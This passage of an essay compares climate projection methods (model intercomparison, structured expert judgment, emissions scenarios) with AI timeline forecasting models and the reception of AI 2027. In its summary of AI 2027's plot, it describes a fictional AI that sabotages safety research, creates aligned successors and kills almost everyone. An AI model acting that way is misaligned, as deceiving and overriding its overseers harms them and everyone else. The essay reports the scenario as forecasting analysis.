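The IPCC's method covered global temperature and sea level, so researchers studying rainfall or local heatwaves often still used the raw average. Hausfather and colleagues suggested dropping models whose transient response was outside 1.4°C to 2.2°C. This removed 40% of the models, and the rest closely reproduced the IPCC's assessed warming. Alternatively, researchers could keep every model and compare them at the same level of warming, such as 2°C, whatever year each reached it. This separates the effects of that warming from its timing.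 Hausfather and colleagues still wanted to keep the hot models for studying unlikely but severe outcomes.

### METR's simpler timeline model

The best-documented comparison of AI timeline models is between the AI Futures Model and the simpler one that Kwa published at METR in February 2026. METR's model has two main equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

f = σ(v(log CS − log E))

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, the researchers can concentrate on the other 1%, which multiplies their effective labour by 100. The exponent α reduces the benefit, so if α is 0.25, research speeds up by 100^0.25, or about 3.2 times.

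The second equation makes f rise along an S-shaped curve, σ, as effective compute CS grows. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation rises from there. Under Kwa's range for v, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. The exponent β sets how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and ζ sets how much adding compute helps.

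The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is late 2032, though METR's note also gives mid-2032. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact date.

| | AI Futures Model, December 2025 | METR's model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Main measure of AI ability | Time horizon, which can grow faster than exponentially | Share of research tasks automated |
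| Limit of automation | AI eventually does all coding | AI approaches 100% of research but never reaches it |
| Research taste | A separate skill that drives takeoff | Not modelled separately |
| One task making up for another | Slightly | Not at all |

METR's model has no separate measure of research taste, so it can estimate when automation arrives but not how fast takeoff would be afterwards. Like the AI Futures Model, it leaves out feedback through the wider economy. Most of its simplifications slow progress in the model, so it shows that a date in the early 2030s does not depend on the AI Futures Model's more speculative parts. It also avoids the AI Futures Model's extreme sensitivity to whether horizon doublings get easier. Changing the one parameter that controls this can move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

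This is a useful check on one model's structure, but not independent confirmation. Kwa based the model on the AI Futures Model, took many parameter values from other timeline models and from asking around, and used a similar path for compute after 2030. In Kuma and colleagues' terms, the two models belong to the same family. Davidson's model and GATE form another, since both use Cotra's method to estimate the compute that AGI requires. Cotra's corrected forecast, Davidson's updated model, GATE, the AI Futures Model and METR's model all give dates around the early 2030s, but because of this overlap they are closer to two sources than five. The dates are also for different milestones.

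After trying variations on the AI Futures Model, Kwa concluded that any reasonable timeline model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. This conclusion is fairly robust within METR's model, where a later date requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. But results from variations on one model are weak evidence about models with a different structure, and forecasters also need to estimate the chance that progress stalls.

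### Three methods in the AI Futures Model

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that three ways of forecasting the Automated Coder gave similar dates. They extrapolate, respectively, time horizons, coding uplift, and the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each method, the forecasters guess what level corresponds to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo, who had guessed the parameters before calculating the dates, was struck that the three methods had "independently" given basically the same answer.

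The methods could easily have given different dates. In the simplified uplift calculation, the wait for the Automated Coder is 21 months if present uplift is 2, as Kokotajlo estimates, but 13 months if it is 4 and 33 months if it is 1.2. For revenue, a tenfold change in the required level moves the date by about 15 months if revenue grows sixfold a year. The similar dates are therefore some evidence that the forecasters' guesses are consistent with one another.

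Agreement among the three methods is much weaker evidence that the date is right. The same forecasters chose the parameters for all three, and had already published dates from the time horizon method. The methods differ only in how they set the capability level needed for an Automated Coder, and share the rest of the model, including the growth of compute and the effect of automation on research. If the model makes compute grow too fast, all three dates will be too early. The trends the methods use are also related, because better coding AI lengthens time horizons, speeds up programmers and brings in revenue.

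The project concedes that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results when choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the output of the simplified uplift model before setting his. The project called the agreement "somewhat encouraging", and Kokotajlo became only slightly more confident.

The forecasters' predictions differ more than their methods do. In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, although they use the same model and much the same data. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) observed that their forecasts for more advanced AI had not converged as the predicted dates approached. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

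### Changing the model moved the date more than new data

When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* timeline model in December 2025, the median for full coding automation moved 3 to 5 years later. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model gave January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new one gave December 2031. The project broke down the five-year difference:

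| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included | 1 year |

One cause of the two-year change was the old model's false assumption that software improvements do not get harder to find. Another was that the model overstated AI's effect on research in the years before full automation, partly because of a bug. The project attributes about 0.6 years of the full five-year change to slower-than-expected growth in time horizons at 80% reliability.

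Lifland's published forecast moved less than these figures suggest. He had distrusted the old model and put his own median at 2030, later than the December 2028 date it produced.

The AI Futures Project soon moved the dates the other way in response to new data, by roughly a year and a half in its April 2026 update. Even this shift was partly judgment, because Kokotajlo reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one after seeing how well Claude Opus 4.6 performed.

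Estimates of climate sensitivity have been far more stable. The most probable value was near 3°C in 1979, and the IPCC's best estimate was still 3°C in 2021, although modellers had rebuilt their models several times. The width of the likely range halved, from 3°C to 1.5°C. Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, write that scientists' views changed little for many years before the IPCC narrowed the range in 2021. They think the published probabilities are still approximately valid, despite later claims of further narrowing.

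Hot models raised the average sensitivity by about 14% between CMIP5 and CMIP6. The new AI Futures Model lengthened the forecast wait for full coding automation, counted from April 2025, to about two to four times what it had been. Later climate scientists knew the 1979 figure and may have been reluctant to depart from it, so the stability of their estimates does not prove them right. But they also had evidence from outside the models that could reveal errors in a new generation. AI forecasters have little such evidence about a period when AI does most of the research.

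### An intercomparison project for AI forecasts

*Introducing AIMIP* (Henn 2026) shows how a young field can start comparing its models. Six groups trained AI-based climate models on weather data from 1979 to 2014 and then simulated the climate through 2024, with the years after 2014 as a test. The models reproduced average conditions well, but some greatly underestimated the warming trend. In a further experiment, the organisers suddenly warmed the ocean surface in the simulations by 2°C or 4°C. The models' results diverged, and some appeared physically implausible.

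To make a similar comparison, AI forecasters would first need to agree on one path for compute, research staff and spending. METR's model starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year, while Epoch estimates threefold, so a difference in forecast dates may come from the starting figures or the equations. Each team could run its model once with common starting values and once with its own to show how much the figures and the equations each contribute.

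Teams would also need shared milestones, so that they all report dates for the same events. They could then report how much time their models predict between milestones, much as climate researchers compare models at 2°C of warming, regardless of when each model reaches it. That would show whether the models disagree about the speed of takeoff or only about when it starts.

Published code would let outsiders find bugs like the one in the *AI 2027* model and trace which assumptions came from earlier work. METR provides a notebook for its model, and anyone can change the AI Futures Model's parameters on its website. But changing parameters does not test the equations. Testing them would require outside teams, perhaps economists or specialists in chip production, to build models without starting from Cotra's or the AI Futures Project's.

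The organisers could then withhold recent data, asking teams to fit their models to results through 2024 and forecast time horizons and revenue for 2025 and 2026. They would have to ensure that nobody chose parameters with the later results in mind. They could also set a common shock, such as no growth in research compute after 2027. Teams would learn little from the withheld data about AI speeding up research, because there was so little automation before 2025, but the shock would show how much the models differ on it. Unlike a GCM, these models do not need a supercomputer, so the exercise would mainly require people's time.

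## Expert judgment where models have no equation

Where scientists have no well-tested equation for a process, they can ask experts for probabilities. Climate researchers have done this formally for the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, and they scored the experts before using their answers. AI forecasters also rely on judgment for several of their most important numbers, but the judgment is mostly their own.

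### Twenty-two experts on the ice sheets

Ice sheets are the largest source of uncertainty in long-term sea-level projections, because models cannot reliably represent how the ice slides and breaks. One feared process is marine ice cliff instability, in which the floating ice in front of a glacier breaks up and exposes a tall cliff, which then collapses under its own weight and exposes another cliff behind it.

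*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports estimates from 22 experts at two workshops in 2018, one in Washington and one near London. The organisers used structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining and combining probability estimates. For each ice sheet, the experts estimated how much snow would accumulate, how much meltwater would run off and how much ice would flow into the sea. They gave a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each quantity at four dates from 2050 to 2300, assuming warming of either 2°C or 5°C by 2100. Because the organisers specified temperatures instead of emissions, the answers did not depend on what an expert thought about climate sensitivity.

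The experts discussed the questions as a group and then answered alone, which took about six to eight hours. On the second day they saw preliminary combined results and could revise their answers, but few did.

The organisers also asked the experts whether extreme outcomes tend to occur together. If the flow of ice from Greenland exceeds an expert's 95th percentile, how likely is the runoff to exceed its own 95th percentile? The answer is 5% if the two are unrelated, but an expert who thinks the same heat would drive both should give a higher figure. Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

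| Sea-level rise from 2000 to 2100 | 2°C of warming | 5°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| From ice sheets, median | 26 cm | 51 cm |
| From ice sheets, 5th to 95th percentile | 3–81 cm | 7–178 cm |
| Total, median | 69 cm | 111 cm |
| Total, 5th to 95th percentile | 36–126 cm | 62–238 cm |

For the totals, Bamber and colleagues added existing projections of the other causes, such as the expansion of warming seawater.

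The IPCC's 2013 report gave a likely range of 6–35 cm for the ice sheets on its highest emissions path. The experts' equivalent range, at 5°C of warming, was 22–112 cm. They were also less certain than the experts in a similar study six years earlier, because research in between had suggested new ways for ice to collapse. They disagreed about the cause of recent ice loss in West Antarctica as well. Seven thought it came mostly from natural variability, seven put more weight on external forcing, and eight gave the two equal weight.

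### How Cooke's method weights experts

Bamber and colleagues did not count every expert equally. They used a method that Roger Cooke, one of the co-authors, developed in the 1980s. The study's supplement, also by Bamber and colleagues, explains the steps:

1. Each expert answers calibration questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. One question in the earlier ice-sheet study asked how much ice Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009/2010. The experts give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, as they do for the real questions.
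2. The organisers score each expert's statistical accuracy, also called calibration. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall below the expert's 5th percentile, 45% between that and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above it.
3. They score informativeness, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower.
4. They multiply the two scores. Experts whose accuracy is below a minimum get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to the product.
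5. They use these weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the real questions.

To score accuracy, the organisers first calculate a mismatch:

D = 2n Σ s ln(s/p)

Here n is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four bands, and p is the share that should have fallen there. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch between s and p at least this large by chance.

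Suppose two experts, A and B, answer 20 calibration questions. A perfectly calibrated expert would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to fall in the four bands. B's ranges are about half as wide as A's. The organisers then ask both for the probability that ice sheets will add more than a metre to sea level by 2100.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bands | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 3, 7, 7, 3 |
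| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.105 |
| Informativeness | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Product | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Weight | 79% | 21% |
| Probability of more than a metre | 10% | 1% |

The weighted probability is about 8%, compared with 5.5% if both experts counted equally. B's narrower ranges do not make up for missing more of the answers. If ten of the 20 true answers had fallen outside B's ranges, five on each side, B's accuracy would have been about 0.0001 and B would have had no weight. Enormous ranges don't earn an expert much weight either, because too few answers fall outside them and their informativeness is low.

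In the real study, the organisers discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the task and scored the other 20 on 16 questions. The best accuracy score was 0.52 and the worst about 0.00000001. Only eight experts passed the minimum of 0.01, and two of those eight together had 58% of the weight.

### Whether the weights can be trusted

The choice of weights can change the result a lot. When the calculation treated the ice sheets as independent, weighting all 20 experts equally gave a median contribution of 81 cm by 2100 at 5°C, while the two experts with the highest accuracy scores gave 51 cm. Giving most of the weight to a few people is reasonable only if their success on the calibration questions carries over to the questions about ice sheets.

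Critics doubt that it does. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that calibration is difficult when experts assess something nobody has observed and whose causes they poorly understand. An expert might know last year's glacier measurements well but have no special insight into the collapse of West Antarctica. Researchers have also disagreed about how to combine the experts' answers. De Vries and van de Wal proposed a different approach for the earlier ice-sheet study, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*.

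Defenders reply that the questions test how well people judge the limits of their own knowledge, which is a different skill from knowing the answers. Experts often lack this skill. Historical estimates of the speed of light and the mass of the electron, for example, were overconfident. Cooke's method has also done well in cross-validation, in which researchers set the weights using some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. Across many earlier panels, the weighted combination was more accurate and more informative than one that gave every expert equal weight. In the ice-sheet study, the American and European panels gave broadly similar results, and dropping any one expert or question never reduced the combined accuracy score below 0.29.

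Cross-validation is good evidence that the weights work for other questions of the same kind, but it cannot show that they work for an unprecedented collapse, because its test questions also have known answers. The scoring is still useful, since an expert whose ranges are far too narrow for familiar glaciers is unlikely to give reliable ranges for an unfamiliar event.

### How the IPCC used the experts' answers

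The IPCC kept expert judgment separate from its main sea-level projection. For its highest emissions scenario, the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Chapter 09* (2021) gives a likely rise of 0.63–1.01 m by 2100, counting only processes that it could project with at least medium confidence. The IPCC also published a wider, low-confidence range that it says includes structured expert judgment and projections of ice-cliff collapse. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives the 83rd percentile of this wider range as 1.61 m, compared with 1.01 m in the main projection. RealClimate (2021) quotes the IPCC's conclusion that a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 "cannot be ruled out".

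The IPCC built the wider range from four projections, taking the lowest and highest value at each percentile. *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* (Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues, 2024) describes the four. Two came from groups of ice-sheet models, one from a single model with ice-cliff collapse, and one from Bamber and colleagues' experts. On the highest emissions path, the probability of more than a metre of rise by 2100 ranged from 2% to 51%, depending on the method.

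The experts' answers were not independent of the models. Bamber and colleagues think the high estimates probably reflect recent studies, including the first model of ice-cliff collapse. One of that model's creators was on the panel. *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable* (2024) cast doubt on whether such a collapse could happen in West Antarctica this century, so the same experts might give lower estimates today.

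### Judgment inside AI models

AI timeline and takeoff models need judgment for quantities that are at least as hard to observe. These include the shape of the time horizon curve, the horizon an AI would need to fully automate coding, and how quickly AI's research taste will improve once it is better than any human's.

In the AI Futures Model, forecasters choose these values, guessing where they lack data. Kokotajlo and Lifland each use their own, and the project publishes their forecasts separately instead of weighting them by each forecaster's accuracy on questions with known answers. The project has graded *AI 2027*'s predicted pace of progress against actual events, but that grade does not show whether a forecaster's ranges are too narrow.

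A panel like the one on ice sheets could give each forecaster such a score. Its organisers could also specify a path of compute and ask how AI would progress along it, as Bamber and colleagues specified the temperature. The forecasters' disagreements about investment would then not affect their answers about how AI responds to it.

### What could serve as calibration questions

The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, has already asked suitable questions. In its survey around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The table adds a skill score for each median forecast, which compares it with a forecast of no change. Where OpenAI's o3 model raised the best benchmark score around the time of the survey, the no-change forecast uses the higher score.

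| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |

The median forecast was very close on two benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench. Some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing Cybench trend, and many thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-Bench Verified, the forecast missed by only seven points but was barely better than assuming no change, because most of the year's improvement had already come with o3.

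Forecasts of AI's wider effects were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, their growth rates would have produced at most about $19 billion. Forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, and a forecast of no change would have been at least five times closer.

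Three other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of a particular danger from its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. A common score for such forecasts is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and lower is better. The medians score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge any forecaster, which is one reason Cooke's method uses more.

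People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well on this survey as people who expected it later. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Weighting forecasters by their scores would probably have kept good forecasters from both camps and left the disagreement about dates unresolved. A person can predict next year's benchmarks accurately and still be wrong about what high scores mean for automating research. Better calibration questions would be closer to the disputed quantities. For example, organisers could ask forecasters to predict the result of a new uplift trial or how well an unreleased model will choose between experiments.

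Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. The AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of its forecasters expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Some of the 17-year gap may come from progress between the two surveys, but much of it probably comes from differences in who answered.

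Discussion alone may not settle differences in expert judgment. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which skilled forecasters and specialists debated long-term risks, including AI, and their estimates did not converge.

### How the wording changes the date

The 2023 survey also shows how much an answer can depend on the question. Its median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but its median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain part of the gap by noting that automating labour requires companies to deploy the machines as well as invent them. Yet 69 years is a long time for employers to keep hiring people when machines do every task better. Many respondents probably did not work out what one answer implied for the other.

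Sarma and colleagues report that framing the same milestone differently can also shift the median by 10 to 15 years. The median for machines outperforming people had changed by a similar amount, 13 years, since the previous survey in 2022, while the median for full automation of labour had changed by 48 years. A real change of opinion is therefore hard to measure unless surveys keep their wording fixed.

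The ice-sheet study reduced this problem by asking for physical quantities at fixed dates and discussing the definitions first. Four of the 22 experts still misunderstood and counted all the ice flowing into the sea, including ice that already displaces water and so adds nothing to sea level. The organisers corrected the figures of the only one of the four whose answers carried substantial weight. AI surveys could adopt the same safeguards by defining each milestone with a test, asking every respondent about it in more than one way, and sending inconsistent answers back for revision.

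### Whether to give one probability or a range

Some critics of AI forecasting accept the use of probabilities but object to precise ones. People develop reliable intuitions by making many forecasts and learning the results, and nobody has had that kind of feedback on the arrival of AGI. If a forecaster has no good reason to prefer 40 or 50 as the median for some parameter, these critics would have them report every value from 40 to 50. This differs from giving a wide probability distribution, which still has a single median. A forecaster who reports a range can still rule out other values. For example, they might be unable to choose between 2031 and 2036 as a median date for AGI but have good reasons to reject 2060.

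Lifland agrees that the parameters are very uncertain and that climate is better suited to grounded quantitative modelling. But a forecast that accounts for everything important has to include some intuitive estimates, and Lifland thinks it is better to publish them in a model than to offer a date with a vague justification. Lifland also notes that intelligence analysts and skilled forecasters routinely use intuitive estimates, often with success. Others add that such forecasters have coped reasonably well with increasingly unusual events. The critics answer that this record shows only that intuition is precise to some degree in some fields, and that AGI may be too different from those fields.

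Lifland's argument is strong against hiding the guesses but weaker against publishing ranges, since modelers can state a range for each guess as openly as a single value.

Climate researchers have had the same dispute. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* cites Le Cozannet and colleagues' argument that expert knowledge of future sea level is compatible with too many probability distributions to justify choosing one. The IPCC's low-confidence range follows similar reasoning. Grandey and colleagues object that without a single distribution, people planning for unlikely but severe outcomes have no agreed high-end figure. They combined the four projections, relying on the ice-sheet models for the middle of the distribution and increasingly on the wider range towards its ends. This gave a 16% probability of more than a metre of rise on the highest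 emissions path. They acknowledge that the result depends on their judgment about which method to trust in each part of the distribution.

A range is sometimes enough for a decision. A city that would raise its flood barrier if the chance of a metre of sea-level rise were above 1% can act on a range of 2% to 51%, but a city with a threshold of 20% cannot. AI forecasters could produce similar ranges by running their models with every value they cannot choose between. For example, the AI Futures Project's simplified uplift calculation puts the Automated Coder 13 to 33 months away, depending on the estimate of present uplift. A company that needs three years to prepare would be too late even at 33 months, but one that needs two years would have to decide which estimate to believe.

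## Emissions scenarios and AI scenarios read as predictions

Forecasters who cannot settle on probabilities can describe a few possible futures instead. Climate researchers do this for emissions, which depend on laws, prices and technology as well as physics. Kokotajlo and his colleagues did the same for AI in *AI 2027*. Many readers took both kinds of scenario for predictions. An error about emissions does not make the climate models wrong, but in *AI 2027* the assumptions are hard to separate from the forecast.

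### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Researchers created RCP8.5 in 2011 as one of four pathways for climate modelling experiments. Its forcing reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, more than twice the forcing from doubled CO2. In this pathway, global CO2 emissions triple by 2100, and coal use grows fivefold. A successor, SSP5-8.5, followed in 2017 with the same forcing and a fuller account of the society behind it, in which countries exploit fossil fuels widely and more people adopt energy-intensive lifestyles.

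Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, explain that RCP8.5 came from the upper end of the baseline scenarios of the time, around the 90th percentile. A baseline describes a world that makes no additional effort to limit climate change. Some other baselines had emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, a pathway with about half the forcing. The percentile shows that researchers had many lower baselines to choose from, but it is not a probability, because nobody draws scenarios at random. Rapid growth in fossil fuels did not seem far-fetched in 2011, because emissions had risen 30% in a decade, clean energy was expensive and electric cars barely existed.

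Many people nevertheless came to describe RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning the most likely future without climate policy. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, which assumed people would turn coal into vehicle fuel once oil ran short. Two years later, Ritchie and Hausfather wrote that business as usual would now lead to about 3°C of warming. In 2020, Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off, so RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year.

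There are still good reasons to run a model with very high emissions. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that one aim of scenario experiments is to study how the climate's response to forcing becomes distinguishable from natural variability. Stronger forcing makes that response easier to see. The world could also reach high temperatures with lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected, or if forests and oceans absorb less CO2.

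These reasons justify the experiment but not the label. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, says that tens of thousands of studies relied on implausible scenarios and need careful reconsideration. How much reconsideration each study needs depends on what it claimed. A finding based on RCP8.5 is still useful if it describes crops in a world 4°C warmer, but not if it describes crops in 2080 "on present trends".

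### The new scenarios of 2026

Van Vuuren and colleagues published their design for the next round of climate model experiments, CMIP7, in April 2026. They judged that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. In their new high scenario, governments roll back existing climate policies, and emissions are "as high as plausible".

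Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they call plausibility "a subjective judgment". They give no probabilities. Other researchers have published probabilistic emissions projections, but Van Vuuren and colleagues think these require too many judgments that the field does not share. They expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between, but leave the size of the difference to later research. Their judgments also depend on scenarios that all ignore the damage climate change would do to the economy, an omission that matters most in the scenarios with the most warming. They acknowledge that actual emissions could fall outside their range.

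The lower end of the range moved too. SSP1-1.9, the lowest scenario in the previous set, had emissions falling quickly from 2020, which did not happen. None of the new scenarios keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century.

To compare the highest scenario from each generation, Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran them all through one simple climate model:

| Highest scenario | Year | Warming by 2100 | 5th to 95th percentile |
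|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2000 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2017 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| CMIP7 high | 2026 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

Every row uses the same climate model, so the fall from 4.6°C to 3.3°C comes entirely from the scenarios. Total CO2 emissions from 2024 to 2100 are about 7,600 billion tonnes in SSP5-8.5 and 3,820 billion in the new high scenario. The range in the last column comes from uncertainty about how the climate will respond. For the new high scenario, that range is 1.8°C wide, more than the 1.3°C difference between the two scenarios.

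The high scenario changed between its April and final versions. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported about 3.5°C of warming for the April version. Pielke calculates that the final version has about a fifth less CO2 from fossil fuels than the April one.

CMIP7 also separates the emissions assumption from the physics more clearly. Earlier rounds gave every model the same CO2 concentrations. Most CMIP7 models will start from emissions and calculate how much CO2 stays in the air, so the range of projected warming will include uncertainty about how much the land and oceans absorb.

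Only part of the reduction in projected warming since RCP8.5 is real progress. In the April version, the medium scenario, which continues current policies, warms by about 2.8°C, or 1.7°C less than RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues examined baseline scenarios that warm by about 3.5°C on average, so they credit policy and technology with about 0.7°C of the reduction. The other 1°C arises because RCP8.5 was never the expected path. They stress that nobody can know what would have happened without the progress. Climate Action Tracker, which follows national policies, has lowered its estimate of warming under current policies from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026, a somewhat larger change than the 0.7°C.

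### President Trump's claim and the reply

According to Eos, President Trump wrote on 17 May that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted that "its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The committee, the IPCC, had made no such admission. The April paper came from researchers who design scenarios for climate models, and the IPCC uses the models' results in its reports. The researchers had withdrawn an assumption about emissions, not a finding about the climate. A projection based on RCP8.5 applies only if emissions triple, so dropping the pathway is no evidence against the climate models.

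Hausfather and colleagues replied that RCP8.5 had never been likely, even without climate policy, and that real progress had made it less likely still. They found it ironic that Trump criticised high-emissions scenarios while his administration supported rolling back climate policy, which is what governments do in the new high scenario.

They also warned that lower emissions do not rule out high warming. Their central estimate for the medium scenario was 2.8°C by 2100, but the range was 2.1°C to 3.7°C, with about a 2% chance of 4°C or more. Warming continues after 2100. In Hausfather's later analysis of the final scenarios, the medium scenario has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150.

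The new scenarios can be misread in the same way as the old ones. Pielke quotes warnings from the CMIP7 documents that the high scenario is not business as usual and that the medium one is not "most likely". In September 2026, Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells nonetheless described the new results as "forecasts" in The New York Times. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, objected that climate scientists had issued no forecasts, and he was right about the word.

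### The story in AI 2027

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. In an AXRP interview, Lifland explained how the five co-authors divided the work. Kokotajlo had the overall vision, and Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen worked on all parts of the story, and Romeo Dean forecast compute and security. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

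The story begins in mid-2025. Until the end of 2026, AI mostly gets better at coding and starts to speed up AI research. In early 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, comes close to automating all its coding, and China steals the company's model. OpenBrain's AI then improves itself, going from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Meanwhile, the AI has developed goals of its own, and there are signs inside the company that it is sabotaging safety research. An employee quits and leaks the evidence, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down.

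In one ending they keep racing. The AI designs successors that share its goals, robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down briefly and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works. The team thought the first ending more likely. They included the second partly to avoid seeming more certain of disaster than they were. They also tried to write a good ending in which people had much longer to make AI safe, but could not find a version that seemed realistic.

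Lifland said the team chose what they considered most likely on the main points, such as the overall pace and how far governments would get involved. Many of the details were unlikely, including the specific goals the AI develops, which the team gave a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have produced the most realistic story either. Suppose an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one, but the chance of at least one over two years is 52%. Lifland thinks the story probably had too few surprises.

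### How newspapers read the dates

When the AI 2027 team started writing, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They kept the story in 2027 because changing the dates would have taken a lot of work and they all still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

The most likely year in a forecast can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and there is an 82% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

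In January 2026, several news outlets reported that the forecast had moved to a later date. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delayed "doom timeline". TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* said the scenario had predicted the destruction of humanity, although people survive in one of its two endings.

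The project replied later that month in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It complained that some reports implied it had been confident about 2027, and that some compared the old most likely year with a new median. Others attributed to Kokotajlo a date that its website had calculated from Lifland's parameter values. The same post gives the history of both forecasters' medians for AGI:

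| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The newspapers were right that the dates had moved later. If a year such as "2028" means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years in nine months, and Lifland's moved by three and a half. Kokotajlo's shift is about a year larger if it is measured from 2027 instead. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, had given the latest dates of the group, and by January the others had moved closer to its estimate of 2032.

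The project is partly to blame for the confusion, because it put the year in the title and, as it concedes, did not report its old medians very prominently.

Calling the change a retreat was also misleading because forecasters should move their dates in both directions as evidence arrives, and by April Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved theirs earlier again. Sarma and colleagues see the January revisions as a healthy sign. They add that a median of 2030 is still far earlier than the medians of 2050 or later that were common five years before.

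### A pathway and a story

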